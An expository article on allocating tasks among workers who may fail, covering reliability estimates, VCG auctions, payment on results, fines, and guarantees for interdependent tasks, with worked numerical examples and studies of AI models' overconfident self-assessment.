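# Task allocation among agents that depend on one another's success: reliability estimates and trust

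## Dividing work when teammates may fail

Task allocation means deciding which member of a group should do which part of a job. The members may be firms bidding for a contract, couriers, routers in a network or AI agents working on the same software. The simplest theory assumes that whoever takes on a task will finish it, so the task should go to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. If workers can fail, whoever assigns the tasks also needs to estimate how likely each worker is to succeed. When the parts of the job depend on one another, that estimate has to cover the whole group, because good work on one part can be worthless if another part fails.

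Computer scientists treat the problem as one of coordinating many programs or machines. Economists apply mechanism design, the study of rules, such as auctions and pay schemes, that lead self-interested participants to a good joint outcome. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) combines the two approaches by assuming that each worker privately knows both its costs and its chance of failing.

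*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of why buyers shouldn't choose by cost alone. One data centre can run a computing job at a cost of £10 and always finishes. Another can run it for £5 but finishes only one time in ten. If the job is worth £60 to the buyer, the reliable centre yields a gain of £50. The cheaper one yields £60 a tenth of the time, or £6 on average, which leaves £1 after its cost. The cheaper centre yields an average gain only if the job is worth more than £50, and at any such value the reliable centre yields a larger one.

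### Probability of success and efficient allocation

The £6 in that example is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The requester is the party that wants the task done, and the worker is the party that attempts it. A centre collects reports, assigns tasks and sets payments. The requester is often also the centre, as when a company runs its own call for tenders.

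A worker's probability of success is the chance that it completes a given task if it is able to attempt it. In *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) describe two carriers who move a package in two legs. The first carrier always fails, and the second would always succeed if the package reached it. The second carrier's probability of success is therefore 1, although the package never arrives.

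Nobody observes such a probability directly, so people act on a reliability estimate, which may be wrong. They usually build it by counting past successes and failures. A worker's reputation is what other agents report about its past performance. Ramchurn and colleagues use "trust" to mean the estimate on which a requester acts, which combines the requester's own experience of a worker with the worker's reputation.

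The efficient allocation is the assignment with the highest expected total value minus total cost. Payments between the parties do not affect this total because they only move money from one party to another. Porter and colleagues give the example of a company outsourcing two separate projects, one worth 300 and the other 200. One contractor would succeed at either project with probability 0.8, at a cost of 100. Its rival would succeed at the larger project with probability 0.7 at a cost of 80, and at the smaller with probability 0.9 at a cost of 90. The expected net value of the larger project is 0.8 × 300 − 100 = 140 with the contractor and 130 with the rival. For the smaller project, it is 60 with the contractor and 90 with the rival. The efficient allocation therefore gives the larger project to the contractor and the smaller to the rival, for a total of 230.

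These calculations make a few assumptions common to most of the literature. Successes are independent of one another. A worker bears its cost as soon as it attempts the task, whether or not it succeeds. Everyone is risk neutral, meaning they care about average gains, not how widely the gains vary. Finally, failures happen despite full effort. Porter and colleagues exclude workers who fail on purpose because they gain from it, and workers who act against their own interests.

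### A project in two parts

The company in the outsourcing example can decide on each project separately, because it keeps the value of any project that succeeds. This doesn't work for parts of a single product, where the value of one part depends on whether the others succeed. Suppose a project is worth 100 only if both of its parts, A and B, succeed. Someone is already committed to part A and will succeed with probability q. For part B, the requester can hire a careful worker, who succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs 30, or a cheap one, who succeeds with probability 0.7 and costs 10. The cost of A is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

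Start with the case in which the project succeeds only if both parts do, and in which B's worker must commit its cost before anyone knows how A turned out. The chance that both parts succeed is the product of the two probabilities, so the expected gains are:

- careful worker: 100 × 0.95q − 30 = 95q − 30
- cheap worker: 100 × 0.7q − 10 = 70q − 10

The careful worker yields 25q − 20 more than the cheap one, which is a gain only when q exceeds 0.8. The extra care always costs 20 but pays off only when A succeeds. At q = 0.9 the careful worker yields 55.5 and the cheap one 53. At q = 0.6 the figures are 27 and 32, so the requester should hire the cheap worker, even though neither candidate for B has changed.

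If either part is enough, as when two workers independently attempt the same result, the project fails only if both attempts fail. The probability of this is (1 − q) × 0.05 with the careful worker and (1 − q) × 0.3 with the cheap one. The expected gains become 65 + 5q and 60 + 30q, so the careful worker is the better choice only when q is below 0.2. A good partner on A makes care on B less valuable here, because B matters only when A fails. When q is above about 0.86, the requester does best to hire nobody for B.

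Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2014), in *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, call these two structures "AND" and "OR", and describe the agents as complementary under AND and substitutive under OR. Larger projects mix the two. A packet crossing a network needs every link on a route to work (AND), but any one complete route is enough (OR). *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) generalizes this with a function that assigns a probability of success to every possible set of agents who exert effort. Much of the recent work it surveys concerns functions under which an agent's contribution shrinks as the team grows. These include "either is enough" but not "both needed", because a worker on B contributes nothing until someone also works on A.

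The choice of worker also depends on timing. If the project needs both parts but B's worker starts only after A has succeeded, the requester pays for B only in that case. The careful worker then gives an expected net value of q × (95 − 30) = 65q and the cheap one q × (70 − 10) = 60q. The careful worker is better at every q above zero, so the requester can choose without knowing how likely A is to succeed.

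| How the parts combine | Careful worker | Cheap worker | Careful worker is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, B's cost committed in advance | 95q − 30 | 70q − 10 | q is above 0.8 |
| Either enough, B's cost committed in advance | 65 + 5q | 60 + 30q | q is below 0.2 |
| Both needed, B starts after A succeeds | 65q | 60q | q is above 0 |

Waiting also saves money, raising the best expected gain from 32 to 39 at q = 0.6, but the project finishes later. The decision to start the project still depends on q. If part A costs 40, the requester should start only when 65q exceeds 40, or q exceeds about 0.62. Some costs cannot be delayed, however. Babaioff and colleagues point out that routers forward packets one after another, but their owners choose and tune the hardware before any packet is sent.

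### What a wrong belief costs

When the project needs both parts and B's cost comes in advance, a requester who believes that q is 0.9 when it is really 0.6 hires the careful worker and gets 27 on average instead of 32. One who believes 0.6 when the truth is 0.9 loses 2.5 on average. A mistaken belief causes a loss only when the believed and true values of q fall on different sides of 0.8, and the loss is then 25 times the distance between the true q and 0.8. Believing 0.99 when the truth is 0.85 therefore causes no loss. Believing that A is certain to succeed when its real chance is 0.3 turns an expected gain of 11 into an expected loss of 1.5.

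Choosing the wrong worker accounts for only part of the requester's shortfall. A requester who expected 55.5 and gets 27 is short by 28.5, but 23.5 of that comes from A being less reliable than they thought, and no choice of worker for B could have recovered it. The wrong choice accounts for the remaining 5.

The same error can reduce the expected gain far more under another structure. If either part is enough, a requester who believes q = 0.9 hires nobody for B. If q is actually 0.6, the expected gain is then 60, whereas hiring the cheap worker would have raised it to 78. If B starts only after A has succeeded, the error has no effect on who should do B. How much effort to put into estimating a worker's reliability therefore depends on how that worker's success affects the rest of the project.

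### Teams with a shared goal and workers with their own

The person doing part A often knows the most about q. *Efficient Teamwork* describes a similar two-task project in which the requester can't observe what the agents can do and must choose one for each task based on what they communicate. Whether the requester can rely on these messages depends on what the agents want.

Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. Members of such a team have no reason to mislead one another. If the worker on A reports a 0.9 chance of success and the true chance is 0.6, it has misjudged its own reliability, and the remedy is better measurement or better communication.

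Self-interested workers may report 0.9 because doing so benefits them. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies an organisation whose head coordinates several independent units using reports from their managers. A manager who cares only about their own unit's results can gain from a false report, because it may lead the head to make a more favourable decision. Two familiar pay schemes have drawbacks. A wage that depends on making the right decision works only if the head already knows what the right decision was. A share of the organisation's total profit does not require that knowledge, but one manager's mistake then lowers everybody's pay. Groves found a set of pay rules that lead managers to report accurately and decide well, even if the head knows only what the managers report. Those rules belong to the same family as the auctions below.

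A bad estimate of q does the same damage in both kinds of group. In the example above, the loss is 5 units whether the worker on A lied or was too optimistic. But a payment rule that removes the incentive to lie does not correct honest mistakes, and a better forecasting method does not help if workers gain by hiding its results.

### Auctions in which nobody fails

The standard way to get self-interested workers to report their costs honestly is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey proposed in 1961. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* presents it for the sale of a single item, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the winner paid nothing, everybody would exaggerate how much they value the item. If the winner paid their own bid, everybody would have reason to bid less than the item is worth to them and would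 have to guess at the other bids.

For hiring, the rule is reversed, so the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid. Suppose three workers can do a job worth 100, at costs of 30, 45 and 60, and none of them can fail. If all bid honestly, the worker with cost 30 wins, receives 45 and makes a profit of 15. It would still have received 45 if it had bid 44, and would have lost the job if it had bid 50. If the worker with cost 45 bid 29, it would win, receive 30 and lose 15. A worker's bid determines whether it gets the job but not how much it is paid, so bidding above or below its true cost cannot raise its profit and may lose it a profitable job or win it an unprofitable one. The requester also caps the payment at the value of the job and hires nobody if every bid is above that.

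The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, extends this to several tasks at once. The centre asks everyone for their costs, picks the assignment with the greatest total value minus total cost, and pays each worker according to the difference its presence makes to everyone else:

payment to a worker = (welfare of all the others under the chosen assignment) − (the best welfare the others could reach without that worker)

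"The others" include the requester, and welfare means value minus cost. For example, a project worth 100 needs parts A and B, and there are three workers who can each do one part and never fail.

| Worker | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 30 |
| Y | 25 | 50 |
| Z | 45 | 40 |

X is the cheapest at both parts but can do only one of them. Giving A to Y and B to X has the lowest total cost, 55. With that assignment, everyone other than X together has a welfare of 100 − 25 = 75. Without X, the best assignment would be Y on A and Z on B, for a welfare of 100 − 65 = 35. X therefore receives the difference, 40, and makes a profit of 10. The same calculation gives Y a payment of 30 and a profit of 5. Z receives nothing, and the requester keeps 30.

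X's profit of 10 equals the amount by which its presence lowers the total cost, from 65 to 55. Lying does not help because, under VCG, a worker's profit equals the welfare of the whole group minus an amount that its own report cannot change. The worker therefore wants the centre to find the best assignment, and the centre can be sure of finding it only with honest figures. If X claims that part B would cost it 45, the centre moves it to part A and pays it 25, and its profit falls from 10 to 5.

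Getting agents to report honestly can be expensive for the requester. Nisan applies the rule to buying a route through a network in which a different owner controls each link. Suppose the cheapest route has two links that cost 2 and 3, and the only alternative route costs 9. The link that costs 2 receives 9 − 3 = 6, and the link that costs 3 receives 9 − 2 = 7. The buyer pays 13 for a route that costs 5, which is more than the alternative costs, because the route needs both links and each owner receives the full saving of 4 on top of its own cost.

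### Honest reporting and willingness to take part

A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an assignment of tasks and a set of payments. It is truthful in dominant strategies if honest reporting is best for each agent no matter what the others report. The second-price auction and VCG both have this property when nobody can fail. Truthfulness in ex-post equilibrium is a weaker property, which requires only that honest reporting be best for each agent when the others also report honestly, whatever their true costs and reliabilities are.

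An ex-post equilibrium is nearly the same as a dominant-strategy equilibrium when each agent's gain depends only on its own private information and on the decisions that follow from the reports. Nisan proves that the ex-post equilibrium becomes a dominant-strategy one once the game excludes actions that no agent would take in that equilibrium. Roughly, a rival that lies about its cost looks to everyone else exactly like an honest rival with a different cost, and honesty is already the best reply to an honest rival, whatever that rival's cost.

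The equivalence no longer holds when workers may fail. Suppose the careful worker on part B will receive 40 if the whole project succeeds and nothing otherwise. If the worker on A truthfully reports a success probability of q = 0.9, the project succeeds with probability 0.855, and the careful worker should take the job because its expected payment of 0.855 × 40 = 34.2 exceeds its cost of 30. If the report is false and q is really 0.6, the expected payment is only 22.8, and the careful worker loses 7.2 on average because the other worker lied. Economists call values interdependent when an outcome's worth to one agent depends on information that another agent holds. Ordinary VCG also stops being truthful here, because a worker can win tasks and raise its payment by overstating its reliability.

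Most of these models let an agent decline and earn zero, so the designer wants every honest agent to do at least as well by joining, a condition known as individual rationality. Without it, the workers with the best alternatives may leave, and honest reports then help the centre choose only among those who remain. In the reverse auction with no failures, the condition always holds because a winner who bids its true cost is paid at least that cost. With failures, it usually holds only on average. Porter and colleagues describe a contractor with a cost of 100 and a probability of success of 0.8 who receives 200 on success and nothing on failure. Its expected profit is 60, but it loses 100 one time in five. The centre could prevent such losses by paying every worker enough in advance to cover the largest cost it might bear, but Porter and colleagues reject this because the payments would be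 unacceptably high for the centre.

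## One task and workers who report their own reliability

Ramchurn and colleagues use the example of a film company that wants to hire a data centre to render images. The finished images are worth 300 to the company, and three data centres could attempt the job. Each centre privately knows its own cost and probability of success.

| Worker | Cost | Probability of success | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
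| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 100 |

The efficient allocation gives the job to worker 2. The company is both requester and centre, and has to choose using only what the workers report.

### How the ordinary auction fails

The obvious approach is to run the VCG auction with expected values. The centre picks the worker with the highest reported net value and pays it 300 times its reported probability of success, minus the best net value available without that worker. If all workers report honestly, worker 2 wins, receives 270 − 100 = 170 and makes a profit of 20.

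But worker 1 can do better by claiming that it never fails. Its reported net value rises from 50 to 200, so it wins and receives 300 − 120 = 180, whether or not it delivers the images. It makes a profit of 80, whereas it would have earned nothing by reporting honestly. The company pays 180 for work worth 150 on average, so it loses 30 on average. It would have gained 100 if the workers had reported honestly.

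Even a worker that would have won anyway gains by exaggerating, since each extra 0.1 of claimed reliability adds 30 to its payment. This happens because the job's worth to the requester depends on the winner's reliability, and the auction calculates that worth from the winner's own claim. In an auction where no worker can fail, the winner's report doesn't affect that worth. If all three workers claim they are certain to succeed, the centre learns nothing about reliability and hires worker 1 because it is the cheapest.

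Paying workers only when they succeed does not always stop them from overstating their reliability. Porter and colleagues describe a centre that picks the worker claiming the highest reliability and pays it a fixed sum if it succeeds. If attempting the task costs nothing, every worker will claim it is certain to succeed, because being picked gives it a chance of payment and no risk of loss.

### Payment on results

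The mechanism that Porter and colleagues propose picks the winner in the same way, but fixes the payment after the work is done. It replaces the winner's claimed probability of success with the actual outcome. If V is the value of the task:

payment to the winner = (V if it succeeds, 0 if it fails) − (the best reported net value without the winner)

The other workers receive nothing. If no worker reports a positive net value, the centre leaves the task undone. The table shows the results of this rule in the film example when worker 2 wins honestly and when worker 1 wins by claiming certainty. A negative payment is a fine.

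| | Worker 2, honest | Worker 1, claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Best net value without it | 100 | 120 |
| Payment on success | 200 | 180 |
| Payment on failure | −100 | −120 |
| Expected payment | 170 | 30 |
| Cost | 150 | 100 |
| Expected profit | 20 | −70 |

Worker 2 earns the same on average as in an honest auction. Worker 1 now loses 70 by lying, the difference between its true net value of 50 and worker 2's 120.

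The company gains 100 from hiring worker 2 whether the job succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the company gets images worth 300 and pays 200. If it fails, the company collects the fine of 100. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013, first presented in 2002) prove that, in general, the requester always ends up with the net value that the runner-up reported. In effect, the winner buys the project from the requester for that amount and keeps whatever the project turns out to be worth.

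The proof that honesty is best takes only a few lines. Let p and c be a worker's true probability of success and cost, and let h be the best net value available without it, according to the other workers' reports. If the worker wins, its expected profit is

p(V − h) + (1 − p)(−h) − c = pV − c − h

A worker that does not win makes zero profit, so it wants the job when pV − c is greater than h and not when it is smaller. An honest report produces this result because the centre compares pV − c with h. A false report can change who wins but not h, so it can't raise the worker's expected profit. This holds whether or not the other workers are honest, so the mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies.

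Worker 1 could win the job by claiming any probability above about 0.73, but every such claim would get it the same unprofitable contract. If worker 2 claimed less than about 0.83, it would lose the job to worker 3 and give up its profit of 20.

Some false reports would serve a worker just as well, however. Worker 2 could report a cost of 120 and a probability of 0.8, which also give a net value of 120, and nobody's payment would change. The mechanism gives workers a reason to report their net value accurately, but a requester who needs the probability, perhaps to decide whether to arrange a backup, can't rely on the reported figure.

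The mechanism also chooses the efficient allocation when workers report honestly. An honest worker never expects to lose by taking part, because it wins only if its net value is at least h. The requester never loses money, because h is never below zero.

### Several independent tasks

All of these properties carry over to several tasks if the tasks' combined value is the sum of their individual values. Porter and colleagues show that the centre can then apply the single-task rule to each task separately. In their outsourcing example, the contractor wins the project worth 300, on which its rival's net value is 130. It therefore receives 170 if it succeeds and pays 130 if it fails. After its cost of 100, its expected profit is 10.

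The rival wins the project worth 200, on which the contractor's net value is 60. The rival receives 140 if the project succeeds and pays 60 if it fails, so its expected profit is 30. The company keeps 130 + 60 = 190 whether or not the projects succeed. The three gains add up to the total expected net value of 230.

Porter and colleagues add that their result still holds if a worker's costs and chances of success depend on which combination of tasks it takes on. The centre then has to compare whole assignments rather than assign each task separately. But some of the guarantees fail when the requester needs several tasks to succeed together, or when one task can't start until another has succeeded.

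### Workers who cannot pay fines

Worker 2 earns 50 if it succeeds and loses 250 if it fails (its cost of 150 plus the fine of 100). A worker that dislikes risk might refuse these terms even though they are profitable on average. Porter and colleagues' example for their single-task rule is similar. The job is worth 210, and the winner has a cost of 60 and succeeds nine times in ten. It receives 100 on success and pays 110 on failure, so it risks losing 170, including its cost, for an expected profit of 19.

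Waiving the fine can invite false claims, because a worker's own cost doesn't always put enough of its money at risk to deter a lie. Without the fine, worker 1's lie would bring an expected payment of 90, which is still less than its cost of 100. If its cost were only 60, its true net value would be 90, so worker 2 should still get the job. But worker 1 could win the job by claiming it was certain to succeed, and would make an expected profit of 30. With the fine, the same lie would bring an expected loss of 30.

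*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) uses the standard term "limited liability" for a requirement that a worker never receive a negative payment. This requirement also causes difficulties in other kinds of contract. *Buying Opinions* (2022) studies a buyer who pays an agent to gather information. If the agent is risk neutral and the contract can include negative payments, the buyer can get the information for exactly what it costs the agent to gather. Under limited liability, this is sometimes impossible.

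The size of the fine can matter even to a worker that cares only about its average payoff. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2014) compares two contracts for an expert who is 90% sure of a prediction. One pays 1,000 if the expert is right and charges 8,000 if not. The other pays 889,000 or charges 8,000,000. Both are worth 100 on average, but many experts who could pay the smaller penalty could not pay the larger one. A worker that would go bankrupt before paying its fine in full has less to lose than the formula implies, so overclaiming may become profitable again.

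Porter and colleagues acknowledge in the 2008 paper that they do not know how to avoid fines in general or how to minimise the workers' risk. Their partial answer is to have the centre repay workers' costs, which it can do only if it can verify those costs afterwards.

Some related problems allow milder penalties. *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* (2016) studies how to allocate a resource to a user, rather than a task to a worker. Its mechanism caps the penalty that a bidder may have to pay later, and bidders still have a dominant strategy.

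In *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time*, Conitzer and Vidali (2014) remove fines in a setting closer to the film example. Several machines can take turns on one job, and each knows how likely it is to finish at each step. The centre always runs the machine most likely to finish next. The machine that completes the job receives a payment equal to the expected further processing time the others would have needed, and the rest receive nothing.

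No payment is negative, because a machine that fails loses only the processing time it has already spent. In exchange, the mechanism gives a weaker guarantee of honesty, since truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy. The mechanism also assumes that the longer a machine has worked without finishing, the less likely it is to finish at the next step.

### Workers who misjudge themselves

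The proof assumes that workers know their own probability of success. Suppose worker 1 sincerely believes that it will succeed with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.5. It reports a net value of 140 and wins. Its contract pays it 180 if it succeeds and fines it 120 if it fails, so it expects a profit of 20, but its true expected profit is −70. The requester keeps 120, which is 20 more than if worker 1 had judged itself correctly. The payment rule therefore protects the requester from a worker's overconfidence as long as the worker can pay its fines, but it doesn't stop the job from going to the wrong worker.

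AI models often overestimate their own reliability. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chance of completing computer tasks from the task descriptions alone. On a set of 100 tasks, all three overestimated their chances, and the weakest model overestimated the most.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points |
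| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points |

Adding the columns gives average claims of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. A centre that believed these claims would correctly rank GLM-5.2 first, but would prefer Qwen3.5-9B to the more reliable Tmax-9B if their costs were equal.

Coding models' estimates of their own success can rank them even less accurately. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks. Before each attempt, another copy of the model inspected the code without running it and estimated the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded on only 22% of tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 70% and achieved 35%, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 64% and achieved 27%. If all three cost the same, a centre that relied on these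 averages would choose Gemini 3 Pro, the least successful.

A model's estimates can still help it choose among tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or about 10%. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. The estimates are therefore useful for deciding which problems to try first, but much less useful for deciding whether an attempt is worth making, because that depends on the actual chance of success.

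None of these experiments paid the models for success or fined them for failure, so they measure self-knowledge rather than the effect of incentives. Fines might lead a worker to correct its estimates if it can learn from its losses.

### Disagreement about success

Payment on results also requires everyone to agree on whether the task succeeded. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a contractor called PoorRender that considers its images good enough for a feature film, but the film company disagrees. PoorRender may honestly report a high probability of success by its own standard even though it is unlikely to meet the company's.

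If the company alone decides whether the job succeeded, it also has a reason to judge unfairly. If worker 2 delivers usable images, the company pays 200 and gains 100 by admitting it. If the company calls the job a failure, it collects 100, and its total gain rises to 400 if it can keep the images. The payment rule gives workers a reason to report their reliability honestly, but it doesn't give the company a reason to report the result honestly. The contract therefore needs a test that both sides accept, or a judge with no stake in the payment.

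Even a precise test can accept an answer the requester did not want. Khaitan and colleagues received two answers that solved the problems as worded but not the problems that mathematicians had meant to ask. In one case, the wording allowed a quantity to be zero, so the equation imposed no real condition. The researchers left both problems out of their main analysis, but under a contract that paid for solving the stated problem, the model would have had a good claim to payment.

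Ramchurn and colleagues respond to differing standards by asking several agents for their opinions of each worker, which creates new incentives to misreport.

### Deliberate failure

A worker might also win a task and then not attempt it. In the ordinary auction, worker 1 gains by doing this, because it receives 180 whatever happens and saves its cost of 100. Conitzer and Vidali prove that machines can gain in the same way in their scheduling problem when payments don't depend on performance.

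Payment on results removes this temptation for a single task. If worker 2 doesn't try, it saves 150 but gives up a 0.9 chance of the extra 300 for succeeding, which is worth 270. In general, a worker gains by not trying only if its cost is greater than pV. Its net value is then negative, so it would not have won the task with an honest report. A dishonest worker can't profit by winning and then giving up either, because it would still owe the fine.

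Porter and colleagues give a similar argument for why deliberate failure would not undermine their mechanisms. They apply it to all of their results in the 2002 version, but only to "many" of them in the 2008 paper. The exception they identify is a project in which some tasks can't start until others succeed. A worker responsible for both an early task and a later one may fail the early task on purpose to avoid the cost of the later one, and Porter and colleagues do not know how to extend their result to that case.

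## Tasks that cannot start until someone else succeeds

When one task has to wait for another, a worker's profit depends on its colleagues' reliability as well as its own. If an earlier worker fails, the later one never starts, so it saves the cost of its task but cannot earn anything by completing it. *Internet of Agentic AI* (2026) models the jobs that AI agents share as a graph in which each sub-task's output is part of the next one's input.

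### A parcel with two possible routes

Porter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a delivery worth 20 to the centre. Carrier 1 can take the parcel all the way by a direct route, but succeeds only one time in ten. It can also take the parcel over the first leg of a relay and hand it to carrier 2 for the second. Each leg succeeds half the time. Each attempt at the direct route or a relay leg costs the carrier 1.

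The relay delivers the parcel a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 5. Carrier 1 always bears its cost, but carrier 2 does so only if the parcel reaches it, so the expected cost is 1.5 and the expected welfare is 3.5. The direct route has an expected welfare of 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, so the relay is the efficient allocation.

For a single task, payment on results depends only on whether the winner succeeds. For tasks that depend on one another, Porter and colleagues propose a rule that uses everybody's results:

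payment to a worker = (value of the actual outcome − cost of the tasks the others actually attempted) − (best expected welfare without the worker)

Without carrier 2, the centre would use the direct route, and the expected welfare would be 1. If the relay delivers the parcel, carrier 2 therefore receives (20 − 1) − 1 = 18. If it doesn't, carrier 2 receives (0 − 1) − 1 = −2, which is a fine of 2.

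| Outcome | Probability | Payment to carrier 2 | Its cost | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both legs succeed | 0.25 | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Carrier 2 loses the parcel | 0.25 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Carrier 1 loses the parcel | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Carrier 2's expected profit is 2.5, the amount its presence adds to expected welfare. But half the time it pays a fine for a parcel that never reached it.

### Why one false report can justify another

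Suppose carrier 1 claims a success rate of 0.5 on the first leg when the true figure is 0. The centre chooses the relay, the parcel never reaches carrier 2, and carrier 2 loses 2 every time. Carrier 2 can avoid this loss by understating its own reliability. If it claims a success rate below 0.25, the centre chooses the direct route, and carrier 2's expected profit rises from −2 to 0.

Carrier 2's lie also leads the centre to the better route. If the first leg always fails, the relay has an expected welfare of −1, compared with 1 for the direct route. More generally, if the first leg's true success rate is q, the relay gives carrier 2 an expected profit of 9q − 2. This is positive only when q is above 2/9, which is also when the relay is better than the direct route. Under this payment rule, carrier 2 therefore gains by correcting a false figure that would lead the centre to choose the wrong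 route.

Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because carrier 2's best report depends on whether carrier 1's report is true. It is still an ex-post equilibrium. If carrier 1 is honest, the centre has the right figures for it, and carrier 2's expected profit is the true expected welfare minus 1. An honest report from carrier 2 lets the centre maximise that welfare, so no other report can earn carrier 2 more.

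Carrier 1 has no reason to tell this lie, because an honest report would put it on the direct route with an expected profit of 1, while lying would leave it with no payment and a cost of 1. But it could make the same claim by mistake, and carrier 2 would lose just as much. A worker that suspects a colleague of overconfidence therefore has a reason to misreport its own reliability. If the suspicion is wrong, and carrier 1 really does succeed half the time, carrier 2's understatement reduces expected welfare from 3.5 to 1.

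Workers' uncertainty about themselves can undermine guarantees even in simple problems. Feige and Tennenholtz, in *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human to forgive divine)*, study a machine that must finish as many jobs as possible by a deadline. A truthful mechanism can achieve the best possible result if the owners know how long their jobs will take, but if they are even slightly unsure, no mechanism can guarantee any constant fraction of that result.

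Conitzer and Vidali found that one machine's lie can also give another a reason to lie in their scheduling problem, although in that problem a machine gets its turn only if the machines before it have not finished the job. In their example, machine 1 has a 0.4 chance of finishing on its first turn and machine 2 has a 0.3 chance, so machine 1 should go first. If machine 2 claims 0.5, it goes first instead, and the first two turns use 1.7 units of processing time on average instead of 1.6. Machine 1 can restore the right order by claiming 0.6, which raises its expected profit by 0.1 because the payment rule reduces every machine's profit by the total processing time. Conitzer and Vidali conjecture that, under minimal assumptions, no mechanism for their problem can make honesty a dominant strategy.

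### Guarantees that cannot hold together

For independent tasks whose values add up, one mechanism can meet four goals: honesty is a dominant strategy, the allocation is efficient, honest workers expect not to lose, and neither does the centre. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can meet all four in general when the value of one task depends on another or one task has to wait for another.

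In their example of the first problem, a project is worth 3 if both of its tasks succeed and nothing otherwise. Two workers can each do a different task, at no cost and without ever failing. If either were missing, the project would be worth nothing, so the payment rule gives each of them the full 3, and the centre pays twice what the project is worth.

A different payment rule could reduce this loss but not eliminate it. Suppose one worker claimed a cost of 2. The project would still be worth doing, so an efficient mechanism would proceed and pay that worker at least 2 to cover its cost. The mechanism must therefore pay at least 2 to a worker that honestly reports a cost of zero, or the worker would gain by claiming 2. The same argument applies to the other worker, so the centre pays at least 4 in total. Neither worker can fail in this example, so the loss arises because the project needs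 both workers, not because they might fail.

The centre also loses money in the delivery example. Carrier 1 is needed on both routes, so the rule pays it 19 if the relay delivers the parcel. Carrier 2 receives 18, so the centre pays 37 in total for a delivery worth 20. On average, the carriers together receive 7.5 after fines, while the relay's deliveries are worth only 5.

If the centre accepts such losses and no task has to wait for another, the other three goals can be met together. The centre pays each worker according to its own result and the reliability that the others *reported*. Suppose that A's worker claims a success rate of 0.9 in the earlier project, which is worth 100 if both A and B succeed. B's worker then receives 90 more if B succeeds than if it fails, whatever happens to A. A false claim about A costs the centre money but does not affect B's worker, who therefore has no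 reason to correct it.

This protection fails when one task has to wait for another, because a worker that never starts has no result of its own. Porter and colleagues prove their second impossibility theorem with a task worth 5 that can start only after a preliminary task succeeds. Worker 1 could do the preliminary task at a cost of 2 and the main task at a cost of 1. Worker 2 falsely claims that it can do the preliminary task for 1, so an efficient mechanism gives worker 2 the preliminary task and worker 1 the main task. Worker 2 then fails, so worker 1 never starts.

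The mechanism cannot compensate worker 1 for this, because a worker unable to do the main task could then pretend to be able to do it and collect the compensation. But worker 1 can protect itself by claiming that the preliminary task would cost it nothing and the main task would cost it 4. The mechanism then gives it both tasks and has to pay it at least 4 for work that costs it 3. Worker 1 therefore makes a profit of at least 1 by lying, while an honest report would earn it no profit.

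Porter and colleagues show that when tasks have to wait for one another and also depend on one another for their value, no efficient mechanism that workers are willing to join can make honesty a dominant strategy, even if the centre is prepared to lose money. Their proof resembles the delivery example. A worker may prefer its place in a relay if the colleague before it is reliable, and a job of its own if not. Its best report therefore depends on the colleague's true reliability, which the centre doesn't know.

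| Type of project | What an efficient mechanism can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Independent tasks whose values add up | Honesty is dominant and the centre does not lose |
| Tasks whose values depend on one another, with no waiting | Honesty is dominant, but the centre may lose |
| Tasks that wait for one another, with values that add up | Honesty cannot be dominant if the centre must not lose |
| Tasks that wait for one another and whose values depend on one another | Honesty is an ex-post equilibrium, but the centre may lose |

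The rule in the delivery example achieves the guarantee in the last row. Zhao and colleagues later extended it to a much wider range of projects, provided everyone is risk neutral about everyone else's failures. However, the mechanism can be difficult to run. Porter and colleagues point out that finding the best route is quick when nothing can fail, but can become intractable on large networks when legs may fail and the centre can buy any combination of them.

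### Repaying costs and sharing the gains

The rule based on everyone's results exposes both sides to losses. Carrier 2 can lose 3 on a single delivery, and the centre loses 2.5 on average. Porter and colleagues show that a centre can avoid most of these losses if it can verify what each worker spent. It repays each worker's actual cost and adds a small, fixed share of the welfare the project produced. If the project produces a loss, the workers bear the same share of it.

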